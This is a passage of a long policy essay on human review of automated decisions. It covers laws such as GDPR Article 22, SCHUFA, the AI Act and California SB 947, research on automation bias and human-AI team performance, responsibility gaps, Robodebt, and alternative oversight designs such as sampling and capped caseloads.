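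An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, for example by serving as a key factor. The agency dropped this category in 2025. A lender whose officers give great weight to a score but genuinely examine each application therefore falls outside the rules, although the same score might count as a decision under *SCHUFA*.

Governor Newsom signed a separate employment law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system when it disciplines or dismisses someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If that person cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing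 that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the result. If the employee asks, the employer must describe her data to her.

The law does not define "primarily", and it lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for long absences from her station, but a colleague had been using her badge. A manager who checks the badge records will find that they support the recommendation. He would discover the error only if he spoke to the worker or her supervisor. The law mentions witness interviews and supervisors' evaluations as possible evidence, but does not require either.

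An earlier, stricter version required employers to investigate independently whenever they used the output, even just to assist in a decision, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Under that version, the employer would have been more likely to catch the badge error, but employers would also have had to investigate when a score merely confirmed what a manager had seen for herself.

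The tests in these laws differ both in how much automation they tolerate and in what a reviewer can change.

| Law | Test | Effect of a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* and the rule against dictation | Named human decision-maker | The official who holds the power must consider the matter herself |
| GDPR Article 22 | Sole automation | Meaningful involvement takes the decision outside the article |
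| *SCHUFA* | Strong reliance on a score | A bank employee's approval may not help if poor scores almost always lead to refusal |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Material influence | Review alone does not exempt a system, and profiling is never exempt |
| UK Act of 2025 | Sole automation, meaning no meaningful human involvement | Meaningful involvement removes the duty to provide the special safeguards |
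| California privacy rules | Substantial replacement | A reviewer who meets three conditions takes the decision outside the rules |
| California SB 947 | Ban on sole reliance, extra duties for primary reliance | A person must corroborate the output |

### Whether the law rewards a nominal reviewer

Critics say that tests based on sole automation encourage organisations to add a person who changes nothing. Suppose the law entitles claimants to human review on request when a decision is solely automated, and the benefits office lets its system suspend 100 claims in a day. If 30 claimants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the office spends 15 hours on reviews. If an officer instead clicks "approve" on all 100 suspensions, at five seconds each, she finishes in about eight minutes. If her clicks count as human involvement, the office saves nearly 15 hours and the claimants lose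 their right to a review.

Regulators do not count a reviewer's nominal click of approval as human involvement. The EU guidelines, the ICO and California's privacy agency all look at what the reviewer can do and actually does, so an office that relies on nominal review has broken the rules on automated decisions as well as misdescribed its procedure. This is a good answer to the charge that the law accepts nominal review. It is less convincing as a deterrent, because an organisation will weigh the saving against the chance that someone proves what happened, and its own files will record that a person decided.

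The netzpolitik.org article *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a case in which four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the city's Court of Appeal found in 2023 that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic. The appeal judges expected Uber to show what its staff had contributed, not just that they had taken part.

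Nominal review is riskier for an organisation that bears the burden of proof. Under SB 947, once an employee shows that the employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but courts can also award damages and legal fees.

Legislators can also reduce an organisation's incentive to disguise automated decisions by permitting them with safeguards, as the UK now does. But this also permits more automation, and the safeguards still take staff time whenever people use them. A test of material influence instead covers assisted decisions as well as automated ones, so an organisation gains little by adding a nominal reviewer. It then has an incentive to describe the system as merely preparatory, which is no easier for an outsider to check than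 a claim of human review.

The people affected by nominal review are best placed to challenge it, but they need records to do so. The Uber drivers in a related case used their GDPR right of access to obtain such information. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported by netzpolitik.org, Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec applied the Digital Omnibus proposals to four past workplace cases and concluded that similar requests could become harder. An employer might, for instance, refuse access because the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The Council's October text is narrower. According to Lewis Silkin, it would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if it can show an abusive intention, such as a series of near-identical requests meant only to cause harm. The rules on access may therefore matter more than the wording of Article 22 to a worker who wants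 to know whether anyone read her file before dismissing her.

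## What a human reviewer is meant to contribute and what approval cannot supply

The phrase "human in the loop" gives a person's position in a process but not their purpose. A worker who learns that a manager read her file before dismissing her still does not know why he read it. He may have been looking for mistakes, or his employer may only have wanted a name on the form. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that presents a system in the best light without disclosing its possible drawbacks. They advise readers who see "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence shows it.

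### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons lawmakers might want a person in the loop. The table applies them to a reviewer in the benefits office, who receives a finished recommendation.

| Role | What the reviewer needs | Can she fill it just by approving the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of errors, of bias, and of results that do not fit unusual circumstances | The evidence, time to check it and power to change the result. For bias, also figures on many claims | No. She has to examine the case, and bias rarely shows in a single claim |
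| Resilience: taking over or stopping the system when it fails | Signs that the system is failing, the skill to work without it, and power to halt it quickly | No. Rejecting one claim leaves the system running |
| Justification: giving reasons | Insight into why the system recommended suspension, and time to explain it, but no power to change it | No. Without that insight, she can only make up a reason afterwards |
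| Dignity: treating the claimant as a person | Time to hear the claimant and, on most views, power to act on what she hears | No, unless a human presence is itself a form of respect |
| Accountability: answering for the result | Power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision | Approval supplies someone to blame, who may not deserve it |
| Standing in: showing that someone has done something about automation | Presence | Yes |
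| Friction: slowing the process | Enough time per case to cause a delay | Yes, though a five-second click causes little delay |
| "Warm body": preserving human jobs | A job | Yes |
| Interface: helping people to deal with the system | Knowledge of the system's terms and time with the claimant, but no power over the result | No. She has to talk to the claimant |

The roles a reviewer can fulfill just by approving a decision are mostly the ones that help the claimant least. Friction is a partial exception, because a delay before a suspension gives the claimant time to object.

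Crootof and colleagues illustrate error correction with MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check and, if nobody replied, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Of the findings that a human had reviewed, 44% were still wrong. The reviewers probably prevented some errors, although the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases.

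The roles can also conflict. A doctors' association may say that physicians must check an AI's diagnoses to protect patients when it also wants to protect physicians' jobs. If the concern is errors, a better algorithm might prevent more of them. Once lawmakers choose a role, as Crootof and colleagues urge, an office can check whether its reviewers fill it. A clerk who can only tell people "that's all the computer will let me do" is at most an interface, though the public may think she is there to correct errors.

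### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on, and that the policies therefore reassure the public about systems whose use it should question.

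Green cites evidence from many fields that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Green also sees a structural problem. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

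A later review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, supports part of this. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them brought losses where the AI was better than the people and gains where it was not. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding test, since a person with AI may fail it and still do better than the same person without AI.

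The other half of Green's argument is about how the requirement helps the people who buy and run a system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and one that may change none is useless. He thinks the court should have examined its doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness instead of relying on the judge to correct for any flaws.

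Human oversight also lets an agency promote an algorithm while avoiding responsibility for it. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

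### Better conditions as a reply

A defender of oversight can answer that when reviewers fail without time, training or information, this shows only that they need those things. Some evidence supports this. In Dane County, human decisions were better than the risk tool's alone would have been, if unnecessary bail is harmful enough, and a tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the algorithm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also cites experiments in which operators caught a system's errors. It describes a design in which the machine proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine proceeds with it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this was more accurate than giving the person every option.

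Regulators have improved conditions for operators before. American railway rules require designers of certain train control systems to account for an operator's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information, and to keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted colleagues to consult and a clear explanation of their task. The workshops were small and recorded participants' opinions of their methods, so they cannot show which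 method catches the most errors.

Green accepts that some improvement is likely and calls its extent an open empirical question. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all, but it does not justify the suspensions the benefits office makes with five reviewers. The office would need 42 to examine every claim properly, and it has not yet hired them. Green would require agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt a system. He also argues that even reviewers who followed every accurate recommendation and rejected every bad one could not fix a system that is unjust when it works as intended, such as one that expands surveillance, and would make such a system harder to oppose.

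### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues specify the conditions that a reviewer would need. They assume that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk and argue that a person can do this if and only if she has four things:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk;
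- self-control, meaning that she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

They regard causal power, epistemic access and self-control as together sufficient for moral responsibility. In their view, effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, so an overseer who deliberately lets harm happen is fully responsible for it but not effective.

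The reviewer in the benefits office handles about 200 claims a day, with 1.8 minutes for each. She has some causal power, because the office will act if she changes "suspend" to "pay". This is more than what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button connected to nothing. But if the best course is to write to the claimant and the screen does not offer that option, she cannot take the action that would avert the harm.

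The reviewer's main difficulty is finding out what she needs to know. In 1.8 minutes she can catch a wrong name on a payslip but not a forged tenancy agreement, so when a document is forged, she does not know to use the power the office has given her.

The reviewer's self-control probably declines through the day. Sterz and colleagues say that if a job is so dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander, the overseer lacks self-control in the relevant sense, however conscientious she is. She may start the morning with good intentions and still abandon them to meet a target of 200 claims. Requiring her to explain overrides can make her both more attentive and more reluctant to override.

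The four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough. Their account is therefore more useful for identifying what a reviewer lacks than for certifying that she is effective. On this account, the reviewer is responsible for missing a wrong name she could have seen, but not for missing a forgery she had no time to discover. Whoever gave her 1.8 minutes, knowing that a proper review takes 15, may be responsible for both. If the reviewer signed a statement that she had examined the file when she had not, she is also responsible for that statement.

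### How responsible people feel when they can only approve

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a narrow choice affects the overseer's own sense of responsibility. They recruited 274 people online to watch videos from a delivery drone that got into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

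Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. Participants with one action did not hold the AI's developer more responsible to compensate, so they assigned less responsibility in total.

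The same group also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine situations, because the AI always left the right action available. Restricting people to approval therefore made the drone safer but weakened the sense of responsibility that oversight is partly meant to ensure. The participants were not trained operators, and nobody could get hurt. The study measured how responsible they felt, which may differ from how responsible they were.

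Reviewers in the benefits office can choose between "pay" and "suspend", and participants felt about as responsible with two options as with six. A reviewer may therefore feel responsible for an eviction that she could not have foreseen in a 1.8-minute review. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to preserve this feeling by adding choices that make no real difference.

### Who is to blame

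The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a larger system fails. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and in Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal damage, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends drugs that are dangerous for the patient, and the nurse whose job is to check the chatbot gets the blame for missing the mistake.

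Crootof and colleagues describe a similar outcome after a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on an American destroyer, the USS John S. McCain. The notice showing which station was steering the ship was in such small type that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting its destroyers with a modified version of the same navigation system.

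The opposite problem is a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs but nobody seems to be a proper target for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias proposed the idea in 2004 for machines that learn, because neither the maker nor the operator may be able to predict what they will do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) extends it to cases where many people, along with the training data, contribute to a harm and none of them can answer for it alone. Suppose the benefits office suspends a claimant's payments because it mistakes the wages of someone with the same name for hers, and she loses her home. The supplier did not know about the employer's records, the manager never saw the claim and the reviewer had no time to check it. If the office disciplines the reviewer so that someone is held responsible, it puts the reviewer in a moral crumple zone.

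In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to prevent such gaps by setting two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires a person to approve each act. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

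If the benefits office considers it wrong to make a sick child homeless, its system fails the tracking condition when it recommends suspension regardless of who lives in the flat. A reviewer who approves the recommendation without reading it does not change that. The tracing condition fails if the manager who set the threshold does not know how often the system confuses people with the same name. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* similarly treats control over drones as control over their purpose, limits and morally significant categories, rather than over every movement.

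These accounts differ on the crash of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes how the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing the road away from a crossing. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a human reaction takes. The driver had been looking down for the previous six seconds, allegedly at a phone, after 19 minutes in which the car had required no action. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber.

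Elish's idea draws attention to what Uber gained from that outcome, but it does not show that the driver was innocent. For Sterz and colleagues, much depends on self-control, which a person whose mind drifts after 19 idle minutes may have lacked but someone who chose to watch a video had and did not use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also look for someone at Uber who understood the car's limits and had accepted responsibility for them. Green's argument puts more of the blame on those who chose the arrangement, even if a better operator might have prevented the harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* would hold the operator fully liable only for malice or serious negligence, and even then would hold designers responsible for failing to provide safeguards against such behaviour.

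Some of this disagreement disappears if blame does not have to add up to 100%. The driver could be seriously at fault without Uber being any less at fault. A dispute remains over cases where nobody was negligent. Under Matthias's argument, there may be nobody to blame, while anyone who accepts the tracing condition would say that somebody should not have put the system into use.

### Three arrangements and a claimed trade-off

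*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* also classifies arrangements by what the person can change. It borrows the "oracle machine" from computability theory, a program that can stop and query an outside source, and treats the human as that source. A query counts as "real" only if the answer affects which outputs remain possible.

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|
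| Trivial monitoring | Let the result stand or stop the process | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question at the end | Choose among several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions along the way | Plan the trip together, from the departure time to the stops |

On paper, the benefits office gives its reviewer an endpoint action, because she can replace "suspend" with "pay". When nobody examines a claim, the arrangement works like trivial monitoring in which nobody uses the power to stop the system. In an involved interaction, the system might prompt her to say whether the payslip belongs to the claimant before it calculates the score, and later whether a suspension would leave a child without a home.

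*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* recommends involved interaction where possible but claims that it has an unavoidable drawback. Each question put to the person shows what the system is working on, which makes the process easier to explain. But as human and machine contributions become entangled, it becomes harder to tell which of them caused a bad result. When the person only makes a single decision at the end, their contribution is clear but the process is more opaque.

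The trade-off is plausible for a long exchange with a chatbot, in which every answer shapes the next question. Calling it "unavoidable" is too strong, because the paper's formal definitions do not prove that it is. If a reviewer wrongly confirms that a payslip belongs to the claimant, a log of her answer makes the mistake easier to trace, and the office may be able to rerun the calculation with the corrected answer. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logging what an operator could see when approving a decision, which would help people explain the decision and judge the operator fairly.

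A single approval at the end also shows only who acted last, which produces moral crumple zones. For cases where responsibility is hard to separate, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* suggests that courts could learn from British asbestos litigation. Workers who had developed mesothelioma after exposure at several firms could not prove which exposure had caused it, and the House of Lords divided liability according to each employer's share of the exposure. A court could likewise divide liability between a supplier and an office, though their shares of a bad decision are much harder to measure than years of exposure to asbestos.

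### Robodebt and errors of policy

A reviewer with enough time, knowledge and power can find claims where the office has misapplied its rules, but she may still approve every claim if the rule itself is unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic instead of AI to check whether people had been overpaid benefits. It compared the earnings they had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If they did not supply payslips or other evidence, the government often spread the annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment on that basis.

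Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and received benefits from January to June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much even in the fortnights when she truthfully declared nothing. But her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, which cannot be worked out from an annual average.

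A reviewer who checked whether this case followed the rule would confirm that the tax figure was right, that the year had 26 fortnights and that the division was correct, and then approve the debt. With 15 minutes instead of 1.8, she would confirm the same things more reliably. An audit against the government's instructions would find no errors in her decisions, and she might score very well on a test with planted arithmetic mistakes. If she obtained the woman's payslips, she could cancel this debt, but the file would look like one more case of missing evidence, and the fault in the policy would remain.

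Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal exposed the fault by considering whether an average income could prove a debt at all. They had the authority to consider the law as well as the file, and in several individual cases from 2017 they decided that it could not. The government did not appeal those decisions, but it continued to average other people's incomes. In November 2019, it conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that the information before the decision-maker could not have established that she owed the money.

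The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind was inconsistent with the law. More human review would have spared some people false debts, particularly if the reviewers had gathered payslips themselves. But the averaging would not end until someone with authority over the rule acted on the advice.

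## Alternatives to having a person approve every case

Requiring a person to approve every case makes most sense if people and AI systems decide better together than either does alone. In experiments, they do not on average, but that average covers very different arrangements, and in some of the more promising ones people do something other than approve cases.

### What people and AI achieve together

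Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI systems did a task separately and together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

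The right comparison depends on what the institution would do otherwise. If the law rules out full automation, the alternative is an officer without AI, and adding AI usually helps. If the institution could lawfully let the system decide, it should compare an officer using AI with either the officer or the system alone, whichever performs better.

The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as a benefits reviewer does. In these tasks, the combinations fell short by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the combinations did better than either the person or the AI alone by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creation tasks the AI can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each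 made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

Results also depended on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research team used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. People who are worse at a task may also be worse at telling when to trust the AI. A hurried benefits officer who is wrong four times as often as the system is more like the people judging hotel reviews than the people identifying birds.

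*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, a sign that the losses might be shrinking. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI, does not support this. It drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did most of the searching for papers and extracting of figures, so the update may contain mistakes that a conventional review would not.

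### Why a human in the loop can be popular without being accurate

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict American pupils' results in a maths test from short profiles. Participants chose between an estimate from a statistical model and one from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Those who had to submit the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often.

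Letting participants adjust the estimates made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. Participants changed 64% of the better estimates but only 60% of the worst quarter, and their changes to the worst were smaller. Yet they were more confident in their predictions than participants who could not adjust the estimates.

These differences are small, and the participants had no information about the pupils beyond what the model had. A profile that led the model to a wrong prediction probably misled them too. An officer who can telephone an employer is better placed to catch such errors, and Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary by the same researchers, accepts that the result depends on the reviewer's expertise and information. The experiment is therefore better evidence against having someone review the same data, which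 is roughly what a benefits reviewer does with 1.8 minutes per claim, than against review by someone who can find out more. It also suggests that adding a reviewer can make a system more acceptable without making it more accurate.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

The simplest change is to remove the word "suspend" from the screen and leave the 82%. Kentucky's judges responded to a recommendation even when they already knew the risk level, so removing the recommendation should remove its influence, along with any extra blame for departing from it. The officer then has to weigh the two possible errors herself. But officers may weigh them differently. A claimant with a score of 82% will keep her money if her officer suspends only above 90% and lose it if her officer suspends above 70%. An office that sets a single threshold can at least publish and defend it. Showing the number also may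 not help people judge when the system is wrong. In the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

An office can also give advice on some cases and withhold it on others. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this with 1,083 people who each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions online. The participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Either fact, used well, was enough to get 76% of the decisions right. The participants also knew that every applicant for an engineering job was a good hire.

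| Advice that participants received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's own best decision on every applicant | 76.2% |
| The same, but withheld where knowing the job could change the answer | 78.8% |
| The best decision for non-engineers, shown for every applicant | 81.6% |
| The best decision for non-engineers, withheld for some personality types | 80.1% |

Withholding some of the ordinary algorithm's advice helped, but the group with the best results received advice on every applicant. The algorithm used for that group ignored engineers when choosing what to recommend, because participants could judge engineers without help. At least half the applicants of one personality type were good hires, but only because the type included engineers. The ordinary algorithm therefore recommended hiring everyone of that type. The algorithm that ignored engineers recommended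 rejecting them all, which was right for most of the non-engineers, and participants often correctly overrode it for the engineers. The difference between the two best results in the table is not statistically significant.

McLaughlin and Spiess also cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that when a system withheld some of its advice, people relied more on the advice they did receive, and that choosing well what to withhold could make their predictions more accurate.

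The hiring game suited this kind of design unusually well because the researchers knew exactly what the participants knew. A benefits office would first have to learn from its records which claims its reviewers get wrong without help, and then give advice on those. Reviewers would also need time to assess the claims on which the system gave no advice. Properly reviewing 200 such claims a day would take 3,000 minutes, but the reviewers have 1,800.

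Another option is to show the advice only after the officer has recorded her own answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the last one. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But in the two cases where the AI was right, only 35.1% of those who judged first got both right, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the assessment first.

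People who answer before seeing the AI's advice can't be misled by its mistakes, but they also can't benefit from its help. The protection did not last. Once the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34.2% in the other group. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not help overall either. An office that wants independent judgement should therefore probably keep the first answer and send any disagreement with the system to a second officer, instead of asking the first to reconsider. This requires someone to examine every case in full, so it suits a court better than an office with 1,000 claims a day.

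### Sending only selected cases to people

An office with too many cases to examine could let most of the system's recommendations take effect and have people decide the rest. The evidence for dividing work this way is encouraging but thin. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour did better than others, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

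Suppose the benefits office sends its reviewers the 120 claims where the system's confidence is lowest, and these contain 30 of the day's 50 errors. If a proper review catches 80% of errors, the reviewers will catch 24, compared with about 5 in 120 claims chosen at random. One in four of the claims they review will contain an error, instead of one in twenty, which should also help them stay alert.

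This advantage depends on the system being uncertain about the claims it gets wrong. A score close to the threshold indicates that the records are ambiguous, but false records can also produce a score far from it. If an employer's return lists wages under the claimant's name, the model may produce a score of 97% even though the wages belong to someone else, and no reviewer would see the claim. If the system's certainty were unrelated to its errors, the 120 least certain claims would contain about 12% of its errors, and reviewers would catch no more than if they chose claims at random. If those claims contained a smaller share of the errors, reviewers would catch fewer.

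Reviewers who see only the uncertain cases cannot tell when the system starts making more errors in the rest. Suppose a software update raises the number of errors in the 880 claims they don't see from 20 to 60 a day. The 120 uncertain claims look the same as before, and the reviewers still correct 24 of them. Detecting the change requires checking a random sample of the claims the system was confident about, because any other way of choosing them relies on someone's guess about where the errors are.

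### Random samples and planted errors

The office could use 20 of its 120 daily reviews for such a sample, but it would then miss up to about four errors a day among the uncertain claims. Over 20 working days, it would examine 400 of the claims that would otherwise go unreviewed. These would contain about 9 errors before the update and about 27 after it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A single day's 20 claims would usually contain no errors before the update and one or two after it, so a manager would learn little from one day's results.

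Reviewers who check a sample find only the errors they notice. If they find 7 errors in 400 claims, the sample may contain only those 7, or 14 if they missed half. To estimate the share they miss, the office can plant errors in the sample, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, the office can estimate that the sample contains about 9 real ones (7 / 0.8). This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

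Small samples can also be falsely reassuring. *AutoAnalysis* reports that an AI model from another company re-examined the figures its system had taken from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if that check caught every mistake, a system that made such a mistake in one paper in ten would pass it about 4% of the time (0.9^30). Vaccaro and colleagues want larger, independent audits.

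Reviewing a sample of cases does not directly protect a claimant whose file is not in the sample. She benefits only if the office acts on the results, for example by stopping automatic suspensions when a month's sample contains more than a set number of errors. The office should choose that number before the review, when nobody has a reason to excuse a bad result.

### Limiting the number of cases

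All these designs take the number of cases as given. Naito proposes limiting it in places such as patent offices and courts. The institution would estimate the review time each submission needs from things it can count, such as pages and references, admit submissions until the estimates reach a fixed total, and make the rest wait. Reviewers would not read submissions to decide which to admit, because that would use up their time. Nor would AI choose, since that would require trusting the kind of system the reviewers are there to check.

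A binding cap stops the growth in volume, which hiring cannot do, so only the time each case takes continues to grow. The preprint server arXiv introduced a simple version in 2026, limiting each submitter to two submissions a month. In Naito's simulation, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if the cap's effect on the load wore off within about six years. The figures are based on assumed ranges, and Naito describes the design as a way to gain time.

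Naito answers the objection that everyone has a right to submit by arguing that this does not include a right to immediate processing. The distinction is reasonable for a patent application, but it does little for a family that may apply for housing support today and wait months for an answer. The benefits office cannot control how many people need help, but it can limit the suspensions it starts to the number its reviewers have time to examine, although some overpayments will then continue.

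### Three positions on where human effort should go

#### Strengthening the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to give the needs of people who oversee AI agents as much weight as the agents' capabilities. Developers would build in pauses at important points and displays that help a person who has lost track of what the agent is doing catch up. Employers would train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them before their attention fades, and give them work that preserves their skills. They mainly argue that today's agents wear down the abilities that overseers need. Overseers must keep those abilities because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so someone must be able to step in while it runs.

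Stepping in is less urgent when a system only chooses between "pay" and "suspend", although its reviewers can lose their skills too. Rotation and practice take reviewers away from their cases, and pauses add minutes to each case, so an office that adopts these remedies has to review fewer cases or hire more people. The remedies make most sense after the office has decided which cases deserve a proper review.

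#### Moving oversight to the institution

Green proposes a two-stage process called institutional oversight. First, before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why those decisions should involve one, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any human oversight of it works. Second, the agency would have to publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or did not suit the decision, the agency could not use it even with a person checking every case.

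This is the only one of the three positions that deals directly with a bad rule. If the Australian government had needed to publish a legal justification for income averaging before Robodebt began, it would have had to answer its own lawyers' 2014 advice or conceal it. But a system's errors and its reviewers' habits change in the years after approval, so the agency would also need to keep sampling its decisions and seek approval again when the results worsen. A majority may also approve a system that is harsh to a minority. And some of the evidence Green requires can come only from use, so an agency would first need permission for a limited trial.

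#### Automating openly and hearing appeals

The argument for open automation is that most approvals in an overloaded office are nominal anyway. If the system in effect makes the decision, the file should record that, and reviewers should spend their time on people who say something has gone wrong. Those people bring facts the system never had, and their cases are more likely to contain errors than cases chosen at random. The UK's 2025 law moves partly in this direction. Sele and Chugunova also doubt that a human in the loop should be the default for every decision of this kind.

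Appeals help only the people who make them, and Cigna expected few of its patients to appeal. Suppose the benefits office's 50 daily errors are 10 wrongful suspensions, out of 100 suspensions, and 40 wrong payments. If five of the ten wrongly suspended claimants appeal and win, the office may report that 5% of its suspensions were wrong, when the true figure is 10%. It will hear about almost none of the 40 wrong payments, because people rarely complain about being paid too much. The people who do not appeal may also be the least able to go without the money, such as the claimant who is in hospital when the letter arrives.

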